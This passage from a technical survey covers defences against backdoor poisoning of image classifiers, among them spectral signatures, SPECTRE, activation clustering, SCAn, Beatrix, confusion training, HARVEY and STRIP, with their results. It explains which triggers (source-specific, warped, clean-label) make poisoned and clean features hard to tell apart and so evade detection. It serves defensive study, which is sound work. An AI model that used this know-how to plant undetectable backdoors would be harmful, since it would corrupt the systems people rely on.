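After SPECTRE and retraining, the pixel and stripe triggers in the table succeeded at most 0.4% of the time. Spectral signatures, by contrast, missed almost all the stripe-poisoned images even when there were 500 of them and the backdoor was at its strongest, so a strong backdoor doesn't guarantee that the poison dominates the variance.

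In an ablation with 125 images poisoned with a single-pixel trigger, the method removed none of them without whitening, 51 when it whitened the features with the ordinary covariance, and 124 with the robust one. Ordinary whitening hides the poison's direction, but it still caught some images because the lengths of the whitened vectors carry some information. In the two-feature example, a poisoned image's squared length would exceed a clean one's by about 12 on average. That difference is easy to see in two dimensions but harder in a hundred, where the squared lengths of clean images would vary with a standard deviation of about 14.

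Hayase and colleagues also tried nine other pairs of classes. With a single-pixel trigger, SPECTRE removed at least 493 of 500 poisoned images and at least 118 of 125, while spectral signatures removed 195 to 491 of the 500. With 125 poisoned images whose triggers varied, SPECTRE removed 108 to 122 for four pairs, but 47 or fewer for the other five. The researchers suspect that in such cases the features of clean and poisoned images have already merged before the layer used for the test. They trained each poisoned network only once, so some of the differences between pairs may be chance. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) later found SPECTRE's results inconsistent across data sets and reported that SPECTRE could not separate poisoned from clean samples on CIFAR-10.

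### Splitting each class in two

Activation clustering uses no covariance estimate and needs no bound on the amount of poison to form its clusters. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) expected real cats and marked cars to form two clusters, because the network relies on different features to classify each as a cat.

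1. Train a network on the suspect set and record the activations of its last hidden layer for every training image.
2. Take one class and reduce its activations to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of one another.
3. Split the class in two with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.
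4. Decide whether one of the clusters is poison.

The last step is hard because k-means produces two clusters whether or not the class contains poison. Chen and colleagues proposed three ways to tell whether it does. The simplest is to compare the clusters' sizes, since an unpoisoned class tends to split roughly in half, while poison forms a smaller cluster of its own. Another is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data by comparing each point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the other. The score is near 1 when the clusters are compact and far apart, and near 0 when the division is arbitrary.

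The third way is to train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the removed images. Chen and colleagues divide the number of images classified under their given label by the number classified under the most common other label. This ratio should be near 0 for marked cars labelled as cats, because the new network should classify most of them as cars, and well above 1 for real cats, most of which it should classify correctly.

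They measured all three on ten classes from handwritten digits (MNIST), American traffic signs (LISA) and film reviews, each with and without poison.

| Measure | Classes with poison | Same classes without poison |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the class in the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| Reclassification ratio | 0 to 0.13 | 3.54 to 315.5 |

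Only the reclassification ratio clearly separates poisoned clusters from clean ones. The closest poisoned and clean cases differ in cluster size by one percentage point, and a defender has to guess how large a poisoned cluster could be. The silhouette scores overlap. The class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison, although Chen and colleagues write that poison always raised a class's score. Reclassification, which they recommend, requires an extra training run. It would probably also fail on clean-label attacks, because a new network should classify an altered picture of a cat as a cat, and the cluster would then pass as clean.

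With 10% of each digit class poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% when Chen and colleagues clustered raw pixels. On the traffic signs, accuracy was 100%. They also tested mixed classes, as Tran and colleagues did with cats and dogs. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6, and accuracy was still 99.9%. As with the merged cats and dogs, the network did not have to learn to distinguish a 7 from an 8, but it still had to distinguish both from a 4.

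On CIFAR-10, Hayase and colleagues got much worse results, even though they used an oracle, which no real defender has, to pick the cluster with more poison. With 500, 250 and 125 images carrying a single-pixel trigger, clustering removed 375, 54 and 11 of them. In the 250-image case, it deleted 375 images in total, and deleting that many at random would have removed about 18 poisoned ones. Since the oracle always picked the right cluster, the clusters themselves must have contained a mix of clean and poisoned images.

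The two-feature example suggests a reason. K-means is designed to find the split that most reduces the squared distances between the points and their centres. Cutting the class in half along the first axis reduces them by about 64 per image, while separating the poison reduces them by only 1.71, so k-means would miss the poison for the same reason that spectral signatures does.

Independent component analysis usually begins by giving every direction the same variance. The two splits would then be almost equally good, at 0.64 and 0.63, and the second figure would rise to 0.76 if the poison's share rose from 5% to 10%. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues, who poisoned at least 10% of each class, found independent components more effective than principal components. Hayase and colleagues used principal components, so they did not exactly repeat Chen and colleagues' test.

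Other evaluations also found the clusters unreliable. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that, for a related clustering method, features separate poorly when the trigger on CIFAR-10 is a single pixel. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that silhouette scores overlapped between image sets with and without triggered images, and that many clean sets scored higher than contaminated ones. That study tested backdoors it had discovered in normally trained models, so its result is weaker evidence about deliberately poisoned training sets.

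### One group or two: SCAn

Source-specific triggers cause a different problem, because they change how the network represents a triggered image. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) first tested ordinary triggers on GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. They added 200 triggered images from one class (0.5% of the training set), and the trigger worked on 99.6% of images from that class and 54.6% of images across all classes. It also worked on 98.7% of images that belonged to none of the classes. The network had learned to react to the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the picture, so triggered images had features of their own.

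A source-specific trigger must not change the label on its own, so the network has to combine it with the content of the source class. When Tang and colleagues plotted the target class along its top two directions, the triggered images were mixed with the clean ones and no longer formed a separate group.

Their answer, the Statistical Contamination Analyzer or SCAn, uses the other classes to learn what normal variation looks like. It models the features r of an image in class t as

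r = μ_t + e,

where μ_t is an identity that all images of the class share and e is the variation from image to image. The central assumption is that e has the same distribution in every class. In face recognition, for instance, people smile or turn their heads in much the same ways whoever they are. A clean class then has one identity and a poisoned class has two, one for the real members and one for the triggered images, with the same variation around both.

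SCAn first estimates the covariance S of the variation from a trusted set of clean images. It then fits each class of the suspect data twice, once with a single average and once with two.

For the second fit, it first assigns the images to two groups at random. It then estimates an identity for each group, computes the direction S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), which best separates two groups of equal covariance, and reassigns each image by which side of the midpoint it falls on. It repeats these three steps until the groups stop changing.

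Multiplying by S⁻¹ has an effect similar to whitening, since it gives little weight to directions in which all classes vary widely. SPECTRE has to estimate the clean covariance from the suspect class itself, while SCAn estimates it from trusted images of many classes.

The test statistic is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better two groups explain the class than one:

J = Σ [(r − μ_t)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ_t) − (r − μ_j)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ_j)],

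where the sum runs over all images of the class and μ_j is the identity of the group to which the image belongs. In the two-feature example J would be about 1,710. A clean class of 1,000 images would not score zero, however, because cutting any normally distributed group in half reduces the distances somewhat, in this case by about 640. SCAn therefore compares classes with one another. It subtracts the median from each class's normalised J, divides by a robust measure of the spread between classes, and flags the class if the result exceeds e², or about 7.4.

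This comparison also shows why SCAn needs a minimum number of poisoned images. If only 10 of the 1,000 images were poisoned, separating them would add about 360 to J, less than an arbitrary split of the clean images would add. Tang and colleagues estimate that SCAn needs about 50 triggered images before it can reliably detect more.

SCAn and activation clustering were tested on 1,376 poisoned models for GTSRB and 320 for CIFAR-10, with thresholds set so that each method caught 95% of the target classes. With source-specific triggers, SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15% of clean classes on GTSRB and none on CIFAR-10, while activation clustering flagged 77.5% and 21.1%. With ordinary triggers, neither method flagged any clean class. Finding the poisoned class is easier than finding every poisoned image in it, so this result is consistent with the poor one that Hayase and colleagues got from clustering.

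SCAn can also judge single images. It flags an image if its class exceeds the threshold and the image falls into the group with fewer trusted images. At a detection rate of 95%, it wrongly flagged 0.32% of clean images on GTSRB and 0.47% on CIFAR-10 under source-specific triggers.

Tang and colleagues also state that source-specific triggers defeat spectral signatures, but they give no figures. They wrongly describe spectral signatures as a version of activation clustering with two principal components.

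The comparisons above used 1,000 trusted images. In another test, SCAn still worked when the trusted set was only 0.3% of the data, and it tolerated contamination in up to 17% of the trusted images. It needs far more clean data when an attack targets several classes at once. With a trusted set of 1%, it began to miss classes once the training data contained eight triggers, each for a different class. With 18%, it could handle 21 target classes out of 43. The method can't work as designed if more than half the classes are targets, because it uses the median class as its standard for what is normal, and that class would itself be poisoned.

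The assumption of shared variation may cause problems even without an attacker, because a naturally mixed class, such as the referees' example of "mammals", could fit two groups better than one. Tang and colleagues expect the assumption to hold for faces, traffic signs and many similar tasks. They tested the method only on images.

### Correlations between channels: Beatrix

SCAn looks for a difference between averages. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* that this difference becomes less informative when every poisoned image has its own trigger. They also dispute the assumption, made by both SCAn and SPECTRE, that features are normally distributed. In their test of a model with a sample-specific backdoor, about 60% of the features departed significantly from a normal distribution.

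The Beatrix method measures which features are active together. Each channel in a convolutional layer produces a grid of values showing how strongly a learned pattern appears at each position. If the matrix v holds these values, with one row per channel and one column per position, the Gram matrix is G = vvᵀ. Its entry for a pair of channels is the product of their values at each position, summed over all positions.

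Suppose there are two positions and two channels. In a clean image, both channels have the values 2 and 0, so they respond at the same position. In a triggered image, the first channel still has 2 and 0, but the second has 0 and 2. The average of each channel is 1 in both images, so the averages can't be used to distinguish them, but the Gram entry for the two channels is 4 in the clean image and 0 in the triggered one.

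Ma and colleagues also use higher orders. For order p, they raise the values in v to the power p before multiplying, then take the p-th root of the result. This gives more weight to strong activations. Orders up to 4 were enough in their experiments.

A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 different Gram entries for each order, too many for estimating a covariance matrix from a few dozen clean images. Beatrix therefore treats each entry separately. From the clean images of a class, it computes the entry's median and median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median), which a few odd images hardly affect. The normal range extends ten such deviations to either side of the median. For a new image that the network assigns to the class, Beatrix measures how far each entry falls outside its range, relative to the limit it crosses, and averages these values over all entries. The defender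 sets a threshold for this average from clean images, for example so that 95% of them pass.

A second stage looks for the target class. It uses the threshold to divide the images assigned to each class into two groups, then measures the difference between the groups with a kernel two-sample test, which compares whole distributions without assuming they are normal. Like SCAn, it compares each class with the median class and treats those with unusually large differences as poisoned.

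Ma and colleagues report that Beatrix reached an F1 score of 91.1% against sample-specific triggers, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. F1 is high only if a detector finds most of the poison and raises few false alarms. They gave Beatrix 30 clean images per class, but it could identify the target class with only 8. It also tolerated up to 5 poisoned images among the 30.

In these tests, the defender checks inputs to a finished model, so the results do not directly show how well Beatrix would clean a training set. Beatrix's second stage also has the same limit as SCAn's comparison between classes. When Ma and colleagues poisoned every class by giving triggered images from each one the label of the next, no class stood out from the others.

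## When poisoned and clean features do not separate

All the methods so far assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean images have different features in the network. When a method fails, the features may be nearly the same, or they may differ in a way that the test did not measure. Only the first case is evidence against the assumption.

### Why the trigger should leave a trace

Tran and colleagues expect poisoned and clean features to separate because the brown pixel has to outweigh everything car-like in the picture, so training should make it one of the strongest signals in the late layers.

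Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed that poisoned and clean samples separate under a wide range of known attacks, but found that the separation can fail even when the attacker controls only part of the training data. They also give a second reason to expect separation in ordinary cases. Recognising cats and spotting a trigger pixel are almost unrelated tasks, so a network is unlikely to learn the same features for both.

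Both arguments describe only a tendency, because training rewards the given label and does not require separate features.

### Two cases where spectral scores found little

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* tested spectral signatures against a clean-label attack on ten pairs of ImageNet classes. Each target class held 800 clean and 100 poisoned images, and the researchers specified which class the defence should examine. The defence flagged the 135 images with the highest scores. In eight of the ten pairs, none of the flagged images was poisoned, while the other two pairs had 55 and 8 poisoned images among those flagged.

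These results are worse than chance. A random draw of 135 images from the 900 would contain 15 poisoned ones on average, and the chance of drawing none is below one in ten million. So in those eight classes the scores did carry information about the poison, but the poisoned images scored lower than the clean ones because they were less extreme along the top direction. A defender could not exploit this by deleting the lowest-scoring images instead, because nothing in the data shows whether the poisoned images have high or low scores.

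The experiment is weak evidence against Tran and colleagues' argument, though. In the paper's main set-up, the victim trains only the last layer of a pretrained network. The features therefore come from layers that never trained on the poison, so training could not amplify the backdoor's signal in them. The backdoor was also fairly weak, since the network assigned only about 56% of marked images to the target class, well below Tran and colleagues' threshold of 90%.

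The second case is the warped trigger. Nguyen and Tran computed the same projections for 5,000 clean and 1,172 warped CIFAR-10 images, and the two histograms overlapped completely. Poison made up 19% of this group, far below the 50% at which the scores fail for purely geometric reasons. Here the network had learned the backdoor, with an attack success rate above 99%. But the attacker in this study also controls the training, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who can only add images to the data set.

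Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, planted warped triggers by altering only the training data. Activation clustering caught 94.8% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10 but none on the traffic signs of GTSRB. SCAn caught 93.1% on GTSRB, so the features there must have differed in some way that clustering missed. With source-specific triggers, SPECTRE found all the poison on CIFAR-10 and none on GTSRB, while SCAn did the reverse. The features did separate in each of these cases, but a defender would have had to know which test to trust.

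Separation also depends on the network. For one attack on CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues plotted the features from a standard ResNet18 with 11.2 million parameters and from a small ResNet20 with 270,000. The features of poisoned and clean images were much further apart in the larger network. Latent separability is therefore a property of a particular network trained on particular data, not of the attack alone.

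### A trigger without a direction of its own

In each of these failures, the network did not represent the trigger as one strong direction shared by all the poisoned images. Nguyen and Tran suggest this explanation for their own result, arguing that in older attacks a few neurons dominate the response to the trigger and produce the spectral signature. They also tried to disable the warping backdoor by removing neurons with low activation on clean images. No matter how many they removed, clean accuracy was never much higher than the attack success rate, which suggests that the warp and the ordinary task use the same neurons.

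The marked cars in Tran and colleagues' experiment show how much a shared direction matters. They were displaced from the real cats by about 81 units in the same direction, which added about 539 to the variance along that line. The largest clean variance was 207. If the pixel had instead moved each car 81 units in one of ten perpendicular directions, with a tenth of the cars in each, no direction would have gained more than about 59, and the natural variation among cats would have hidden it. A method that measures each image's overall distance might still detect the cars, because they would be as far from the cats as before, but projecting the images onto the top direction would not reveal them.

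### Planted patterns and natural ones

A better test on the same features might fix some of these failures, but *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that no test can fix all of them, because a planted pattern can be identical to a natural one.

The argument starts from robust statistics, the field that spectral signatures comes from. Guarantees there depend on knowing something about the uncorrupted data, for instance that it roughly follows a normal distribution. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, so a detector can only find a pattern that occurs in a small share of the images and predicts their label. Many harmless patterns also fit that description.

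To illustrate this, the researchers added computer-generated hats to some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a test image from another class then shifted the network's prediction towards "cat". Someone who collected photographs of cats, a few of them wearing hats, could have ended up with much the same data set. A detector that looks only at the data has to classify both data sets the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them.

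Some triggers occur naturally, without an attacker. Besides the tennis ball mentioned earlier, the paper cites a finding that pasting deer antlers onto CIFAR-10 pictures from other classes makes a network more likely to classify them as deer. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* also studies backdoors in models that nobody had poisoned. Nguyen and Tran searched for a small pattern that would make a clean CIFAR-10 network classify any image as an airplane. The resulting pattern was shaped like an airplane and big enough to overwrite the picture. Natural triggers like these are evidence for the class, so a defence that deleted every image containing one would also delete the class.

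The paper argues from examples and does not prove a formal impossibility theorem. The examples also leave considerable room for detection in practice. Pasted hats may well look pasted, although the paper mentions that more careful editing could make them blend in. Cameras would not produce a brown pixel in the exact centre of 500 photographs, but using that fact for detection requires knowledge about photographs, which is the paper's point. The argument rules out a detector that works without assumptions, and leaves open how well a detector can do with reasonable assumptions.

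Besides latent separability, the paper identifies three assumptions behind existing defences:

- Some defences assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape. The hat breaks this assumption.
- Others assume that poisoned samples do nothing to improve the network's accuracy on clean ones. Clean-label samples can violate this, because an altered picture of a cat still teaches the network something about cats.
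- Certified defences guarantee that no attack below a certain size can succeed. They need the common features in the data to be enough for good accuracy, yet many useful features occur in only a few images, so in practice the guarantee covers only small amounts of poison.

### Looking for the strongest feature

The paper's own choice is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "has cat ears" or "has a brown pixel in the middle", and its strength is the difference that one more training example makes. Let g(k) be the average output of networks trained on exactly k images with the feature, measured on other images that also have it. The output is the margin by which the network prefers the given label. The strength at k is then

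s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because one more training picture of it helps a network a lot with that breed, while one more picture with grass in it changes very little.

To measure a trigger's effect, the researchers put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, gave them all the same label, and trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. Networks trained on more marked images had larger margins on other marked images. The number of marked images in training did not affect the margin on clean images.

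The argument that the trigger should be the strongest feature has two steps. First, if the attack works, g is low when the training data contain no poison and high when they contain all of it, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. Second, the paper argues that if an equally common feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. The second step is less convincing, because a defender whose data contain both a planted trigger and a stronger natural feature would remove the natural feature and keep the poison.

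The defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so the method estimates the strength of every possible group of images at once. It uses datamodels, an earlier technique that approximates a network's output on one image as a sum of weights, one for each image in its training set. Each weight estimates how much the presence of a training image raises or lowers the margin on the image in question. For CIFAR-10, this gives a table of 50,000 by 50,000 weights. The strength of the feature shared by a group of images is then approximately

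(average weight of the group's members on one another) − (average weight of all other images on the group).

Marked cars labelled "cat" should score highly, since each one makes the network more confident that the others are cats, while clean images add little to that confidence. The paper proves that if the weights are accurate enough and the trigger is stronger than every other equally common feature by a large enough margin, the poisoned images are exactly the group with the highest value.

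Finding that group is hard. The defender doesn't know its size, and even if they did, the search problem is NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known. The researchers instead start from a random group and repeatedly make the one-for-one swap with an outsider that most improves the value, stopping when no swap helps. They repeat this search 1,000 times for each of several group sizes. Images that often appear in the final groups get high scores, and the defender deletes the top-scoring 10%.

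The assumption held well in seven of eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, where strengths computed from the true list of poisoned images gave an AUROC between 0.970 and 0.999. In the eighth, the AUROC was 0.609 because even half of the training set contained so many triggered images that adding more changed nothing, and the measured strength was close to zero. Training networks on 30% of the data raised the AUROC to 0.993. A real defender would have had trouble diagnosing this problem, because doing so required knowing which images were poisoned.

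Without the true list, the search gave AUROCs from 0.744 to 0.955, which was still good enough to remove the backdoors. The networks classified 10.7% to 75.6% of triggered test images correctly before cleaning and 83.1% to 85.1% afterwards, within one percentage point of their accuracy on clean images. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Another method, which assumes that poisoned samples do not improve accuracy on clean images, did better on both measures in six of the eight settings. It did worse in the other two, both clean-label, as the paper's analysis would predict.

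The main obstacle is computation, since each setting required training 100,000 networks. The method is therefore useful as a test of the idea, but hardly as a way to clean a large data set.

### Confusion training

Qi and colleagues draw a different lesson from the failures. The defender can train a network purely for detection, even if it classifies images poorly, because the attacker has no control over how the defender uses the data. Most detection methods instead use a network trained in the usual way, which lets it learn the backdoor, and they work only if the poisoned samples then stand out.

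Their method, confusion training, needs a small held-out clean set and works as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data in the usual way, so that it learns the backdoor.
2. Continue training with two batches at each step. One comes from the suspect data with its given labels. The other comes from the held-out clean set, with random wrong labels.
3. Give the second batch more weight, and draw new wrong labels every time.
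4. Flag every training image that the resulting network still assigns to its given label.

In the running example, the second batch labels images with wheels "frog", then "ship", then "deer", and the labels for images with whiskers and wings change in the same way. The network therefore loses the link between ordinary features and labels. It keeps the link between the brown pixel and "cat" because the pixel never appears in the held-out images. The marked cars remain among the few images for which the network's prediction matches the given label.

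If the wrong labels in step 3 were fixed, the network could memorise both batches and would then flag the whole training set. Because the random labels always exclude the true one, the network's accuracy on clean images can fall below chance, so the false rejection rate on CIFAR-10 can fall below 10%. The held-out images don't need human labels, since the backdoored network from step 1 can label them. In practice, Qi and colleagues run several rounds and drop the images with the highest loss after each, which raises the share of poison in what remains. They also use a mixture test similar to SCAn's to limit the search to classes that look suspicious.

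The experiments cover eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, including clean-label attacks and several that make poisoned and clean features hard to tell apart. The table shows the range of results for two sizes of held-out clean set.

| Held-out clean images | Poisoned images caught | False rejection rate | Attack success rate after retraining | Clean accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 96.0% to 100% | 0.3% to 3.5% | below 5% | 92.4% to 93.5% |
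| 250 | 84.3% to 100% | 2.0% to 21.4% | at most 5.2% | 91.7% to 92.7% |

On GTSRB, the method caught at least 94.2% of the poisoned images in every attack, including 99.6% of the images with warped triggers that activation clustering had missed entirely. On a CIFAR-10 set with no poisoned images, it discarded 2.2% of the set when it had 2,000 held-out images and 12.5% when it had 250.

Confusion training replaces the assumption of latent separability with the assumption that the held-out set is free of the trigger and contains the normal features of the data. The requirement to contain normal features brings back the problem of natural triggers. Suppose 1% of the pictures in a class share some harmless feature. With 250 held-out images, or about 25 per class, there is a 78% chance that none of those 25 shows it. Nothing then trains the network to unlearn the feature, and the method may flag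 the images that have it. With 200 images per class, the chance drops to 13%. The smaller set led to many more false rejections, probably in part because it missed such features. Qi and colleagues attribute the increase to the smaller set being a poorer approximation of the clean data.

The method's reliability also depends on the network. The method was stable with ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121, which Qi and colleagues attribute to the latter two being harder to train. A defender can avoid this problem by cleaning the data with one network and training another on the remaining samples.

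### Learning the backdoor first

HARVEY, which Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) present in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, uses no held-out clean set. It relies on earlier work showing that networks usually learn poisoned samples more easily than clean ones. Several previous defences used this difference to pick out trusted clean data. HARVEY instead trains a network to be as good as possible at the backdoor and bad at everything else, because the backdoor is easier to learn.

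The method first trains a network briefly on all the data and keeps the half of the images whose labels the network predicts most confidently. If 10% of the data is poisoned and all the poisoned images fall into this half, they make up 20% of it. The method then trains a new network on this half and makes one pass over the remaining images, running training in reverse on any that the network still classifies correctly so that it unlearns them. Next, it runs this network on the whole training set and marks an image as suspect if its given label gets a probability above one half. The half of the suspects that the network labels most confidently becomes the training data for the next round.

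After 20 rounds, the network has learned the backdoor very well and is so biased towards the target class that it also flags most of the real cats as suspect. HARVEY therefore uses the network from the first round, which can still recognize cats to some extent without the trigger, to return clean images to the training set. The final network then trains on all the unflagged images.

Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY against six attacks on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. Most of the attacks used a poisoning rate of 10%. On CIFAR-10, this means about half of the samples in the target class are poisoned, the point at which spectral scores break down. HARVEY detected at least 97.3% of the poisoned samples in every test. The attack success rate ended below 2%, and clean accuracy fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

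The method discards a fair amount of clean data. In the least precise case, warped triggers on CIFAR-10 with a small network, only half of the discarded images were poisoned. By the paper's figures, it discarded about 5,000 clean images, a false rejection rate of 11%. Still, cleaning CIFAR-10 and training the final network took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data, accuracy dropped by less than a point.

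The new assumption is that poisoned samples are easier to learn than clean ones. Zhao and Wressnegger tested it by adding many copies of one clean image, which the network also learns very easily. The attack success rate stayed at or below 2.6%, though clean accuracy fell to between 88.1% and 92.3%.

Zhao and Wressnegger did not test HARVEY against source-specific triggers. The assumption that networks fit poisoned samples first looks more doubtful for these triggers, because the network has to learn a combination of the trigger and the content of the picture. Qi and colleagues tested anti-backdoor learning, an older defence that relies on the same assumption, against a source-specific trigger on CIFAR-10, and the attack still succeeded 99.0% of the time. HARVEY's repeated rounds might make it more effective against such triggers.

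### Judging samples with an outside model

The defender can also avoid relying on the suspect network's features by using a model that was not trained on the suspect data. CLIP, a public model trained on pairs of images and captions, scores how well a picture fits a description. For a marked car labeled "cat", it would most likely score "a photo of a car" much higher than "a photo of a cat", and the defender could flag the image because its label doesn't match. This check doesn't depend on how the suspect network represents the pixel or on whether poison makes up 1% or 50% of the class.

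The defender now has to assume that the outside model can recognize the classes, which is reasonable for cats and cars but much less so for chest X-rays. The defender also has to assume that the outside model has no backdoor that responds to the same trigger, even though such models are trained on large amounts of unchecked web data. Simply comparing labels would also miss clean-label poison, since an altered picture of a cat still matches the label "cat". To catch those samples, the defender would need additional evidence that the picture itself is unusual, and would again have to decide which unusual pictures are harmless.

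## STRIP: blending an input with other images and measuring entropy

STRIP, short for "strong intentional perturbation", is a method by Gao and colleagues that heavily alters each input many times and examines how the model's output probabilities change. It does not use the network's features, so it can work even when poisoned and clean images have similar features.

### A digit that stays a 7

Gao and colleagues explain the idea with a network for MNIST's handwritten digits. Its backdoor makes it classify any digit with a small square in the bottom right corner as a 7. They took a clean picture of an 8 and blended it with pictures of a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. The predictions varied a lot between blends. Then they put the square on the 8 and repeated the four blends, and the network predicted 7 every time. The same thing happened when they blended three other digits with 1,000 pictures each.

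Blending a clean picture with another obscures the evidence for its class, so the prediction depends heavily on the other picture. If the picture contains a trigger, every blend contains it too, and the network has learned to predict the attacker's chosen class when the trigger is present. Attackers want an input-agnostic trigger because it works on any picture, but that means it also works on blends. The more reliable the trigger is, the more constant the predictions become. A source-specific trigger can escape the test because its effect depends on the rest of the picture.

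To test a photograph of a car with the brown pixel, STRIP would blend it with other images, say a ship, a frog and a deer. If the model still labels all three blends "cat", the input is suspicious. This requires the pixel to keep its effect when blending dilutes its colour and the picture no longer looks much like a car. Tran and colleagues measured the pixel's effect only on ordinary cars, so it is unclear whether STRIP would catch this trigger.

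### The algorithm

The defender chooses the number of blends, N, and a threshold. For each incoming image, the method then works as follows:

1. Draw N images at random from the held-out clean set. Their labels don't matter.
2. Blend each of them with the incoming image by taking a weighted sum of the two images' pixel values.
3. Run the model on all N blends and record the probabilities it assigns to the classes.
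4. Compute the Shannon entropy of each of the N outputs.
5. Average the N entropies.
6. Flag the incoming image if the average is at or below the threshold.

The model also classifies the unblended image as usual, and the user can accept that label if the image passes.

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. If the model gives class i the probability yᵢ, and there are M classes, the entropy of the output for blend n is

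Hₙ = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ, summed over i = 1, …, M,

and the score of the incoming image is

H = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) / N.

Suppose there are three classes and the model's output for a blend is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The base-2 logarithms of these probabilities are −1, −2 and −2, so the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. For the output (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the large probability contributes about 0.03 bits and the small ones about 0.07 each, for a total of about 0.16 bits. The entropy is 0 when one class has probability 1. It is highest when all classes have equal probability, reaching log₂ M bits for M classes, or about 3.3 bits for ten classes.

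### Uncertain predictions and different predictions

The STRIP score averages the entropies of single predictions without comparing the predictions to each other. It therefore doesn't quite measure the randomness of the predicted classes, which is how Gao and colleagues describe it and what the example with the digits suggests. Suppose a model with two classes predicts (1, 0) for one blend and (0, 1) for another. The labels are opposite, but each prediction is certain, so both entropies are 0, the score is 0 bits, and STRIP would flag the image as triggered.

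A score could capture the variety of labels by averaging the N outputs before taking the entropy. In this case the average output is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. In general, the entropy of the average output equals the STRIP score plus a term that measures how much the outputs differ from their average.

STRIP still works because a network usually splits its probability among classes when given two overlapping photographs. On CIFAR-10, clean images had a mean entropy score of 0.97 bits in one of the tests, about the same as if the network had split its probability evenly between two classes on every blend. On MNIST, the mean was only 0.196 bits, about what would result from giving 97% to one digit and 3% to another every time. The network therefore tended to be confident about blended digits, although the predicted digit varied from blend to blend.

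This helps explain why MNIST was the hardest of the three data sets. Suppose ten blends of a clean digit produce ten different labels, each with 97% confidence, and ten blends of a triggered digit all produce the label 7 with the same confidence. Both images get a score of about 0.19, although the labels make them easy to tell apart.

*When the World Lies* (2026) adapts STRIP to backdoored world models, which predict how a robot's or game character's surroundings will change so that a planner can choose its actions. Because the output is an action, there are no class probabilities from which to compute entropy. The researchers instead blend each camera frame with eight clean ones and measure how similar the eight outputs are. This separated clean frames from those with a patch trigger perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. For a trigger that adds a pattern to the frame, the AUROC fell to 0.72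 because blending weakened the trigger's effect on the chosen action.

### Setting the threshold from clean inputs

The defender has no triggered inputs to learn from, so the threshold has to come from clean ones. Gao and colleagues compute the score of many clean inputs, take the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of these scores, and assume that the scores follow a normal distribution. In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. For a false rejection rate of 1%, the threshold is therefore

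μ − 2.33σ.

The CIFAR-10 network with a mean of 0.97 had a standard deviation of 0.30, which gives a threshold of 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.27. The paper reports 0.28, and rounding in the published mean and standard deviation could explain the difference. Each model needs its own threshold, but the defender can find it without training other models.

The normal approximation fits this network's scores well, even at the low extreme. The lowest score among 2,000 clean images was 0.029, which is 3.1 standard deviations below the mean. In a sample of that size, a normal distribution would put one or two images at or below that level.

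The normal curve fits MNIST less well. The entropy of clean digits has a mean of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074, so zero is only 2.65 standard deviations below the mean. The curve puts about 0.4% of clean digits below zero, although entropy cannot be negative. If a defender chooses a false rejection rate below 0.4%, the threshold is negative and the test passes every input, triggered or not. Gao and colleagues mention this problem for a rate of 0.05%, which gives a threshold of about −0.05.

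Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) dropped the assumption in a follow-up, *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, which shares three authors with the original paper. They sort the scores of 2,000 clean inputs from lowest to highest and use the 20th as the threshold for a false rejection rate of 1%. The threshold can no longer be negative, but it now depends on a few unusual images. If the clean inputs are a random sample, the actual rate on new inputs could plausibly be between 0.6% and 1.5%.

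Sorting also makes the threshold more sensitive to any triggered images in the trusted set. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 inputs carry the trigger and all score near zero. The 20th-lowest score then falls in the middle of the triggered inputs' scores, so about half of all triggered inputs will pass. With the CIFAR-10 figures above, the normal formula would still give a threshold of about 0.19, because 40 images barely change the mean and standard deviation.

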